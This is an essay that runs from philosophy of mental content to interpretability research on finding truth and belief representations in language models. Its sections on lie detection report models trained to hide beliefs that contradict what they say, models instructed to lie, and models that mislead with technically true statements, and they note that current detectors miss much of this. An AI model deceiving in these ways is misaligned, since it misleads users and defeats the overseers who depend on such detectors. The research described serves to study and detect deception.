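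Causal links rule out many interpretations. None of these theories allows the frog's signal to be about the Moon, the number 3 or a cherry on a distant tree, which eliminates the rivals that Putnam created by permuting objects. The remaining candidates are all in the same place at the same time. They include the fly, the food and the speck, as well as the fly's undetached parts and brief stages, like the alternatives Quine raised for "rabbit".

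Philosophers who choose differently among these candidates may agree on every causal and historical fact about frogs, so more facts of that kind will not settle the matter. Neander favors specks, arguing that vision scientists need that content to explain how the frog sees. Bergman, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, responds that the frog's signal is mildly indeterminate, like a vague word, but that human beliefs need not be. This seems the most plausible view of the simplified frog, because nothing it does depends on the difference between food and specks. A person, however, can infer "It isn't food" from "It's plastic" and still believe that it is a dark speck, so inference can distinguish contents that causal links do not.

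Theories that rely on selection also face a problem with Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of Davidson that forms by chance when particles collide in a swamp. Swampman talks as Davidson did, but he has no evolutionary history, so these theories imply that nothing in his head represents anything. Millikan and Neander accept this, and compare the intuition that he has thoughts to the belief, natural in 1700, that there could be water without H₂O.

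### Whether experiences of red track anything red

Mendelovici and Bourget argue that tracking theories sometimes give a clearly wrong answer, and their main example is colour. When people see a ripe tomato, they represent a vivid, warm quality, redness. Their visual states probably track something like a disposition to reflect mostly light with a wavelength of about 650 nanometres. Redness doesn't seem to be a disposition or to have anything to do with wavelengths. Properties with different features are different properties, so people represent one property and track another. Mendelovici and Bourget call this the mismatch problem, and think it also affects hot and cold, sweetness and moral value.

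A defender of tracking can say that people represent a single property in two ways, by seeing it and by doing physics. Mendelovici and Bourget reply that this might explain why we can't infer one description from the other, but not why the properties have different features. The defender then has to say that redness really is a disposition to reflect light, or that the vividness belongs to the experience and not to the colour. Mendelovici and Bourget see little reason to believe either claim except to save the theory.

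The argument therefore depends on how far people can tell what redness is by looking. If looking reveals its nature, the mismatch is real. If looking only lets people recognise a property whose nature they must discover in some other way, redness could be a disposition without looking like one. A tracking theorist can accept Mendelovici and Bourget's description of how redness appears and still deny that its appearance shows what it is.

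A long-armed theory has the same problem if it relies on tracking to give colour concepts their contents. Mendelovici and Bourget prefer to start from conscious experience. On the phenomenal intentionality theory, what it is like to see red either is, or produces, the representation of redness, so no mismatch can arise. On this view, experience anchors thought in something internal to the person but separate from the inferences that connect their concepts.

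Twin Earth is a problem for this anchor. Oscar and Twin Oscar have the same experiences, so experience alone can't make one man's thought about H₂O and the other's about XYZ. Abstract thoughts, such as those about political systems, also don't seem to come with experiences that match what they are about. Piccinini, in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, objects that many mental states with content are unconscious, and that consciousness can't help explain those. In the discussion below his post, Mendelovici answers that the representations neuroscientists study may not be about things in the same sense as a thought that 2 + 2 = 4. That may be true, but it doesn't address standing beliefs, which people have even when asleep. Mendelovici and Bourget are inclined to say that these beliefs have no content of their own and are only dispositions to have conscious thoughts.

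### Building on a first tier

Chalmers thinks philosophers made little progress on content between about 1995 and 2015 because they wanted one theory to cover everything. Causal theories and theories based on experience work fairly well for perception but seem hopeless for a concept like democracy. Inferentialism and interpretivism do better with democracy but leave too many rival interpretations. Two-tiered theories explain a first tier of simple contents in one way and the rest in another.

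Robbie Williams uses Neander's theory for the contents of perception. On his view, the contents of a person's beliefs and desires are whatever makes the best sense of that person, given what they perceive. His account of perception therefore gives Neander's answers about frogs, and it shares her mismatch problem if that problem is real.

In *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, Pautz also relies on the best interpretation, but he starts from conscious sensory experience, which he does not think we can explain in physical terms. Suppose Karl sees a tomato. His experience represents something round and red, and this is part of his evidence. An interpretation that assigns him the belief that a cube is in front of him would make him unreasonable, so it is wrong. Pautz calls experiences "anchor points" because they rule out such deviant interpretations. He infers that beings who behaved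 like us but had no experiences would have no determinate beliefs, because they would have no evidence. He admits that his theory is incomplete until someone explains what makes one interpretation better than another.

Mendelovici's own theory starts from immediate contents, which belong to experience itself. Other contents derive from how a thinker would spell out a thought in terms of these. Chalmers counts this as a kind of inferentialism, because the links from a thought to its immediate contents are inferential.

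His own first tier might include colour, space and time, consciousness, number, "not", "I" and "now". He thinks people have some of these concepts through acquaintance, a direct awareness of what the concept is about. He thinks others, such as logical concepts, may get their content from their inferential roles. Each further concept gets its content from its inferential links to concepts below it. These links must be a priori, meaning a person could justify them without relying on observation.

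Chalmers uses knowledge as an example. Its links to truth, belief and justification might include these rules, some conclusive and some provisional:

1. If a claim is false, nobody knows it. (Conclusive)
2. If a person does not believe a claim, they do not know it. (Conclusive)
3. If a person has a justified, true belief, they know it. (Provisional)
4. If the belief rests on a falsehood, they do not know it. (Conclusive)
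5. If they are right only by luck, they do not know it. (Provisional)

We go down the list until a conclusive rule applies. If none does, the last provisional rule that applies decides the case. Suppose Sam looks at a station clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and comes to believe, correctly, that it is three o'clock. The first two rules don't apply. Sam provisionally knows the time by the third rule. But the belief rests on the false assumption that the clock is working, so Sam doesn't know the time by the fourth rule.

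The content of "know" is then an assignment of verdicts to possible cases. It must make the conclusive inferences preserve truth in every case, and the provisional ones in as many cases as possible. If several assignments do this equally well, the content is indeterminate between them.

"Water" works in a similar way, so the theory can account for Twin Earth. Oscar and Twin Oscar both make inferences that apply "water" to something like the main clear, drinkable liquid in their surroundings. Their short-armed roles and this condition are the same, but the liquid that meets the condition is H₂O around Oscar and XYZ around his twin. A short-armed role can therefore help determine reference, provided that the surroundings contribute too and concepts like "drinkable" and "here" already have their content.

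Chalmers thinks the most serious objection is that the account may be circular, because whether an inference is a priori seems to depend on what its concepts mean. Fodor and Lepore made the same objection to appeals to analytic inferences. Chalmers considers replacing "a priori" with a psychological mark, such as the one Christopher Peacocke suggests, that people find certain inferences compelling without basing them on anything else. He is not confident that such a mark exists.

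### Whether the anchors do all the work

Kuhn has a more general objection to every impure inferentialism. An anchor prevents us from reinterpreting the states it is attached to, but we can still swap the referents of all the other states. He concludes that only the anchors explain content. On his view, inferential roles in Chalmers's theory are "epiphenomenal": they accompany content but do not determine it. If Oscar's experiences justify a priori the thought that there is water in the glass, then what the thought is about was already implicit in those experiences.

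A result in logic makes it possible to test this objection. A theory whose terms are all anchored except one implicitly defines the remaining term if, whichever objects exist and whatever the anchored terms apply to, at most one way of applying the remaining term makes the whole theory true. In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved that, in first-order logic, where "all" and "some" range only over objects, a theory implicitly defines a term exactly when it implies an explicit definition of that term in the anchored vocabulary.

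In a hypothetical family of four, Ruth is a parent of Carl, and Carl and Maya are the parents of Dana. Everyone but Carl is female. "Parent" and "female" are anchored, but "grandmother" is not. "Grandmother" could apply to any of 2⁴ = 16 sets of people, including the empty set.

| What we hold fixed | Sets that "grandmother" could apply to |
| --- | --- |
| What "parent" and "female" apply to | 16 |
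| Only the definition "A grandmother is a female parent of a parent" | 16 |
| The anchored terms, plus "Every grandmother is female" and "Every grandmother is a parent" | 4 |
| The anchored terms, plus the definition | 1 |

Neither the anchors nor the definition alone limits what "grandmother" can apply to. The anchors are not about grandmothers. As for the definition, if "parent" related everyone to everyone, "female" could apply to any set, and "grandmother" would apply to the same set. With the anchors and the two weaker inferences, the word could apply to Ruth, to Maya, to both or to neither, but with the anchors and the definition, it can apply only to Ruth. Swapping Ruth for Maya would make the definition false, since Maya's only child has no children.

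So Kuhn is wrong that we can always reinterpret the unanchored terms. Anchoring "parent" and "female" does settle who is a female parent of a parent, as he could reply, but it also settles who is a father and who is a woman without children. The anchors therefore leave many possible contents for "grandmother", and its inferences determine which one it has. Similarly, a single correct pair helped the program that matched two people's concepts find the other pairs, because the concepts were related to one another.

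This defence works best for concepts that have definitions, and few ordinary concepts seem to have them. If "know" has no definition in anchored terms, then by Beth's theorem any first-order theory of knowledge allows the word more than one extension in some possible situation, even with the anchored terms fixed. Adding verdicts about more cases does not avoid this, because the theorem also covers theories with infinitely many sentences, and the definition it guarantees is still finite. Chalmers accepts that a short list of rules gives only an approximate content, which may be wrong in hard cases. For an exact content he relies on descriptions of entire possible worlds, which no person could take in and which may be too long to state in a first-order sentence.

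Addition shows another way out. Suppose "zero" and "successor" (the next number) are anchored. Two rules then fix the meaning of "plus": *x* plus zero is *x*, and *x* plus the successor of *y* is the successor of *x* plus *y*. Applying them repeatedly gives 57 + 65 = 122, which rules out the function in Kripke's puzzle that gives 5. Yet addition has no first-order definition in terms of zero and successor alone. The rules fix the meaning because the anchors restrict us to the ordinary numbers, each of which is finitely many steps from zero. Beth's theorem also covers interpretations with extra numbers that are not, and in those the rules leave some sums open.

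Kuhn's objection has more force here, because so much depends on the anchor. People have used "successor" only finitely many times, so Kripke's puzzle arises for that word as well. Chalmers puts "successor" in the first tier, but he has only tentative suggestions about how such concepts get their content. Any indeterminacy in the anchors also carries over to the terms that depend on them. If causal links leave open whether "parent" and "female" apply to people or to brief stages of people, a suitably adjusted definition of "grandmother" leaves the same question open.

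## Looking for a model's beliefs by logical consistency

Neural networks are good for testing how far the relations among states can determine their interpretation, because researchers can record every state inside a network and change any of them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which statements a language model (a network that generates text by predicting what comes next) represents as true. In effect, they looked for the model's representation of truth by its inferential role, since they relied on the logical relation between a statement and its negation instead of a list of true statements.

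Researchers looked inside the model because its output is unreliable evidence of its beliefs. Training a model to imitate human writing can make it repeat common misconceptions, and training it to produce text that people rate highly can reward mistakes the raters don't notice. The model might still represent the truth internally, since doing so helps with many tasks.

### Activations and probes

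A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then updates each list in a series of layers, using information from other tokens. The numbers at any stage are the model's activations. In most current designs, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token's activations are the natural place to look for a judgment about a whole statement.

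A probe is a small, separate program that takes activations as input and outputs a number, such as the probability that the statement is true. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, so researchers with a successful probe often say they have found a truth direction.

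Researchers usually train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested a method of this kind on a model with 33 billion parameters. Probes trained on other subjects classified 83% of scientific statements correctly. On negated versions of such statements, like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was only 41%, which is worse than guessing. Training on the original scientific statements and on negated statements about companies raised this only to 53%. The probes had learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the training data but was not truth. For example, a probe that detected whether the words in a sentence usually go together would do well on the original statements and badly on their negations.

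Labels also exist only where people already know the answers. Burns and colleagues wanted a method that could work where they don't.

### Two requirements on a pair of answers

Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations for the last token.
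3. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word comes last.
4. Train a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities p(yes) and p(no). Training makes the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the questions:

Loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

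The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises that solution. If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25. The loss is zero only if one answer gets 1 and the other gets 0, which excludes any deviant valuation that makes a sentence and its negation both true or both false.

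Burns and colleagues describe the second term as the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. This principle suits truth better than belief, because a model may have no opinion about a statement. A model with no opinion on whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even should give each answer a probability of 0.5, but the loss penalises that more than a confident guess. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, later proposed a probe with more than two classes.

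In tests on ten sets of questions, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models. Choosing the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability, after correcting for a bias towards one label, was right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. Burns and colleagues also put absurd answers in front of the questions, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. For one model, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have had knowledge that it did not express. However, putting correct answers in front of the questions had a similar effect on the model, so the absurd answers may have disrupted it for some reason other than being false.

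### Perfect scores for wrong answers

The table gives p(yes) for three questions. In every row, p(no) is 1 minus p(yes).

| What the probe detects | Are cats mammals? | Can penguins fly? | Is 22 + 59 = 237? | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The incorrect answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the question mentions an animal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

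The second row swaps true and false throughout, as with the dual gates, and a perfect solution stays perfect. Burns and colleagues knew this, and in their tests they tried both ways of labelling the probe's answers and kept the more accurate one. Choosing between them this way requires knowing the correct answers.

The third row is an instance of a theorem in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023). Let h be any property that each question either has (1) or lacks (0), and let p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe therefore has zero loss, and it answers yes exactly when a question has the property. Three questions allow 2³ = 8 patterns of answers, all with zero loss, and a hundred questions allow more than 10³⁰.

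A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes, after a correction to the loss. The second term of the original loss rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1, so reversing the scores 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the loss from 0.05 to 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues changed that term to reward both equally, which makes the loss 0.02 in either case. We can then reverse any probe's scores on whichever questions we like without changing the loss.

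The theorems do not determine which probe training will find. A linear probe can detect a property only if the model's activations encode it in a suitable form, and Burns and colleagues had argued that few of the encoded properties would be as consistent as truth. Whether they are right depends on the model and the text, and Farquhar and colleagues tested the claim by adding distractions to the text.

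### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used questions about whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the texts and "Shed" to the rest. They then trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Many of them instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

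Next they replaced the odd words with a character's opinion, inserting "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. A model also trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and a clear effect required about five statements of her view. The activations still contained information about the review's own opinion, since a probe trained with labels classified it well.

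In a third experiment, the text never gave Alice's opinion on the question being asked. It explained that she disliked capitalism and answered incorrectly whenever a passage was about a company. Almost half of the probes produced Alice's wrong answers about companies and correct answers about everything else.

Farquhar and colleagues note that even "Alice's opinion" is only one interpretation of what the probes in the second experiment detected. Each text had "positive" or "negative" in two places, Alice's opinion and the proposed answer, and the probes may have detected whether the two words matched. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, from its content. In those terms, the experiment identified a vehicle but left at least two candidates for its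 content.

Logical consistency also seems to have contributed little to the method's original success. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler method, which takes the difference between the activations for the two answers and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. This method ignores consistency, yet its accuracy was 70.1%, only about one percentage point lower. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on more questions than we would expect from their accuracies. Both methods probably find whatever differs most prominently between the paired texts, which was often truth in the original tests. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, a 2024 paper on repairing the method, similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, but that the next most prominent need not be knowledge.

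These models are now far out of date, but the theorems do not depend on how capable a model is.

### What more logic would add

Negation is a weak test because it treats true and false alike. Burns and colleagues suggest using "and", which does not, to find out which of a probe's two groups contains the truths. If the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Penguins can fly" in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so "Cats are mammals and penguins can fly" must be false. The group that contains this conjunction is the false one.

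This removes the reversal, provided that the model represents conjunctions correctly and that "and" expresses conjunction. If "and" meant "or", the compound would be true, and the same procedure would choose the wrong group. Researchers can rely on the meaning of "and" because they already understand English.

The rule for "and" also excludes some accidental properties. A probe that detects mentions of animals would score "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" as true, even though it scores the second part as false. But a probe can assign true and false to simple statements in any way and still pass, as long as it scores compound statements by the truth tables. Only one of these assignments is correct about the world, and if the simple statements are logically independent, the others describe ways the world could have been.

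Levinstein and Herrmann made a similar objection to contrast-consistent search. They listed several properties that could pass for truth, including being true in some other possible world, being believed by most Westerners, and being true and easy to verify. The first is the strongest example, because the truths of any possible world are consistent. The other two are consistent only where people have settled views. If most Westerners have no opinion about the number of stars in the Milky Way, then "it is even" and "it is odd" both lack the property, which breaks the rule for negation. Adding unsettled questions could therefore exclude these two, but not the first.

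Representing beliefs that are not its own can help a language model predict text. For example, a model can better continue a text by a believer in phlogiston if it represents what that person would say about burning wood. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people, because this helps to predict text on the internet. Burns had suggested that there would be few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own beliefs. But researchers would still have to choose from even a short list, and consistency gives no reason to prefer the model's view of combustion to the phlogiston believer's.

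### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, concluded that consistency is one requirement among several. They proposed four, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy**: the representation is mostly right about questions on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs. This resembles Davidson's principle of charity.
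- **Coherence**: it respects logic and gives the same verdict on different wordings of the same claim.
- **Uniformity**: the same way of reading the activations works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use**: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces text.

Their example of coherence is that "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "The dog is to the left of the cup". The scores should still match if "left" and "right" swapped meanings, as in the example of the person with few beliefs about left and right. Accuracy could rule out the swap, because testing it involves comparing the scores with where the cup is.

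Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing the activations and seeing how its output changes. Suppose a model is advising someone who wants to save money and is choosing between a $50 record player and a $75 one. If they push the activations for "75 is bigger than 50" towards false and the model then recommends the $75 one, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

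The accuracy test rules out the phlogiston chemist, but a well-informed expert whom the model is imitating is harder to exclude. The expert may agree with the model about everything that people can check and disagree only about, say, string theory. We can't choose between them by accuracy, since nobody knows who is right, and both sets of views may be coherent and uniform. The remaining criterion is use, but the model also uses its representation of the expert's views when it writes the expert's lines. We would have to say which uses are appropriate to the model's own beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that researchers don't understand well enough how these models work overall to give a general test.

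### From concepts to propositions

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that explaining a system's behaviour requires knowing its attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" are both active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition is not enough either, because a system that expects a war differs greatly from one that has a war as its goal. He proposes a long-term project called thought logging, which would produce a running list of a system's attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will achieve it.

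He calls this a version of radical interpretation, with the computational facts about a network in place of a speaker's behaviour. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he allows generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat could have.

Chalmers divides most theories of content by whether they appeal to information or to use. Information is what a state correlates with, and use is what the state goes on to cause. A probe alone shows only a correlation, and correlations are easy to find. One team trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that probes could read the position of the pieces from its activations. The team then changed the activations that corresponded to a black piece on one square so that they corresponded to a white one, and the network's moves became more appropriate to the altered board. This result is much better evidence than the probes alone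 that the activations represent the board.

A model's use of a claim is less convincing evidence of belief when its other responses don't fit the claim. In another experiment, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit seems to have changed a set of responses rather than one belief.

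Chalmers also points out that ordinary probes need known answers for training and cover one proposition at a time, and that it isn't obvious how to extend them from beliefs to goals. Contrast-consistent search dealt only with the need for known answers. The experiments with Alice show why the attitude matters, because a model can represent that a review is positive as its own verdict or as Alice's, and we can't determine which from a probe that tracks "positive". On externalist views like Putnam's, the contents of a model's attitudes also depend on its surroundings. Chalmers suggests either including facts about those surroundings in the interpretation or settling for content that doesn't depend on them.

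### Truth probes in 2026

The trouble with negation depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models and concentrated on one with 32 layers. From layer 4 on, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10, they classified statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia" almost exactly backwards. By the middle layers, they handled both kinds well. The early probes had probably found a surface feature, and a researcher who looked only at those layers would have mistaken it for truth.

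For statements that take several steps to check, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" or a claim about how many of five cities are in Germany, truth directions appeared only in later layers and were less stable from one layer to the next. Asking the model to assess correctness also changed the directions and could help a probe work on other factual tasks. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, this is good accuracy with limited uniformity.

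Detecting lies is a more demanding test, since the tester has to know what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and checked these beliefs in the models' written reasoning. He also instructed 31 other models, the largest with a trillion parameters, to lie. On instructed lies, all four detectors did better with more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a detector that read the written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 82% when lies and honest statements count equally. It succeeded partly because Cooney had chosen models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

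Burns and colleagues had hoped to find knowledge that models do not express. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (October 2026) answers "Mostly Not". Even a perfect truth probe could miss some deception, because a speaker can mislead people with statements that aren't false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three openly available models and found that some reliably mislead in this way.

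## Finding every explanation of a small neural network

Burns and colleagues searched large models for a single representation and had to guess which other properties might be mistaken for truth. In a small enough network, researchers can list and test every candidate explanation. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this with small networks trained on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They asked whether the networks' explanations are identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that the evidence and the stated criteria single out one answer. They found several incompatible explanations at every stage.

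An explanation of this kind has two parts. It describes an algorithm, and it locates that algorithm in a circuit, which is a subset of the network's units and connections. Méloux and colleagues tested both of the usual strategies for finding one:

- Where, then what. Researchers look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself, and then interpret its units as logic gates. They check how often the circuit makes errors, and whether the units' activity always matches the values that the gates should have.
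- What, then where. Researchers write down an algorithm and look for the parts of the network that carry out its steps. They check the match by changing values inside the network.

Each strategy produced more than one explanation. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. Several algorithms also matched the network, some of them in more than one place. The same problem appeared in larger networks and in networks trained for different lengths of time, with noise, or on several tasks at once. A follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, found that wider layers led to many more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage a network to use fewer connections helped only slightly.

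### Six circuits for one function

A hand-built network shows how so many explanations can fit. It has four hidden units, each with a weight and each either on (1) or off (0). It outputs 1 if the weights of the units that are on add up to more than zero.

| Inputs | "Either" (+1) | "Both" (−1) | "First only" (+1) | "Second only" (+1) | Total | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
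| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test a circuit, we switch off every unit outside it. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to choose which units to keep, and six of the resulting circuits still compute XOR. The two smallest of these six share no hidden units. One computes "either but not both", and the other computes "first only or second only".

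Each of these small circuits also has several interpretations. In the circuit with "either" and "both", activity in each of those two units can stand for true or for false, which gives four labellings. For example, if activity in the "either" unit means false, that unit computes "neither", and the output is true when "neither" and "both" are both false.

The last step can also be read in two ways, as "either and not both" or as "exactly one of 'either' and 'both'". The two readings differ only when "both" is on and "either" is off, which never happens because "either" is on whenever "both" is. With two readings of the last step for each of the four labellings, eight interpretations fit everything the circuit does on its four possible inputs.

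### Swapping a value between two runs

Researchers can rule out some of these interpretations by creating the missing combination themselves. They use a method called an interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates with a network that does arithmetic. For the circuit with "either" and "both", it works like this:

1. Run the circuit on the base input, (0, 0). Both units are off, and the output is 0.
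2. Run it on a source input, (1, 1), and record that "both" is on.
3. Run it on the base input again, but set "both" to the value it had in the source run. "Either" stays off.
4. The total is now −1, so the output is 0.

If the last step is "either and not both", the output should be 0, because "either" is false. If the last step is "exactly one of 'either' and 'both'", the output should be 1. The swap rules out the second option, which reduces the eight interpretations to four. Evidence about inputs and outputs could not have done this, because no input makes "both" true while "either" is false.

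An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map from the network's states to the algorithm's states makes all such predictions correct. Chalmers used a similar condition against Putnam's rock example. His condition concerned transitions that never actually happen, but researchers can make such transitions happen in a network. A change in the output after a swap shows that the network uses the value, which a probe's success does not show.

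Researchers usually summarise the results as interchange intervention accuracy. *PLOT* (2026) defines this as the share of tested pairs of base and source inputs for which the network and the algorithm give matching outputs after the swap. In the full network with four hidden units, swapping the value of "either" gives the same output as the "either but not both" algorithm for 14 of the 16 pairs (87.5%). The outputs differ when the base is (1, 0) or (0, 1) and the source is (0, 0). In the algorithm, turning off "either" changes the output to 0, but in the network "first only" or "second only" keeps it at 1.

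So a circuit can work perfectly in isolation and still be a wrong account of the network that contains it. The score of 87.5% also overstates the match, because the algorithm predicts a changed output for only five of the 16 pairs, and the network does not match the prediction on two of those.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that can improve the score by training a network on the swaps. In a small example with AND, one training update brought the accuracy to 100%. Engineers can use this method to build networks that follow a known algorithm, but it doesn't help to explain networks already trained in the ordinary way.

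Swaps can't show which of the four labellings is right, because a swap changes a unit's activity but not what we take that activity to mean. They also can't show how finely to divide the algorithm. If we treat the four hidden units as a single variable, the network passes every test whether we describe it as counting how many inputs are 1 and then checking whether the count is one, or as working out the answer in the hidden layer and repeating it at the output.

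It can also remain unclear where a network represents a variable. If one layer passes a value unchanged to the next, swapping that value in either layer has the same effect. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a network and an algorithm can agree under corresponding interventions without this showing each variable's location. To determine the locations, researchers must also require that each variable have its own block of the network.

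### When the map may be anything

Large networks often spread a value over many neurons and use one neuron for several purposes. Researchers therefore use a more flexible method, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls a distributed interchange intervention. They translate a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between two runs, and translate the result back so the network can continue.

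This method depends on the translation, or alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that does the task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite. Strings of text do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer preserves all the information about the input.
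- In every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers, so its outputs are the same as the algorithm's.

The proof works because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Since every input produces distinct activations in a layer, the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's value at that step, and store it in one of the new coordinates. After a swap, the map can translate the new combination into whatever activations make the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. Most of the algorithm's computation then happens in the map.

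Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable. They prove, for example, that an untrained transformer (the usual design for a language model) almost certainly preserves all the information about its input, if we ignore rounding. But a network with only the "either" and "both" units would lose information. It would have the same hidden state for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no map could make it match "first only or second only".

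Geiger and colleagues treat the theorem as a triviality result like those about rocks, because without a limit on the map, every such network implements every such algorithm. So causal conditions alone don't prevent triviality. Researchers who use distributed interventions also drop Chalmers's further requirement that each component have its own region of the system. They had good reasons to drop it, but they then need some other limit on the map.

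### Maps that worked on untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether researchers could find one by training. They compared three kinds of map. The first left the neurons as they were, the second was linear and could only rotate or reflect the space of activations, and the third was non-linear and varied in complexity.

One task was to decide, given four items, whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the network's third layer, which might suggest that this layer no longer stored the results for the two pairs. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

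The other task used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA and then picks the right name. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect for all of them before training. The largest model began to succeed at the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly throughout training.

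These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. In the untrained models, the map must have supplied the algorithm. But an algorithm for the first task that copies the first item before computing the answer scored about 50% with every type of map, even the complex ones. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, so the maps in this experiment were probably not complex enough to represent it.

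### How to limit the map

The most common limit is to allow only linear maps. This is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store each piece of information along directions in the space of activations. In the experiment with names, the linear maps' scores rose during training roughly as the model's own scores did, as we would expect if the maps detected something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task themselves.

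There is growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can also produce false matches, by linking causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. In one example, a more flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. This could happen if the network stores gender in one place and a change in another place would affect the verb. If the map links the two places, swapping the gender also changes the second place, which affects the verb. A false match doesn't prove that the network lacks the variable, because the network might store it non-linearly.

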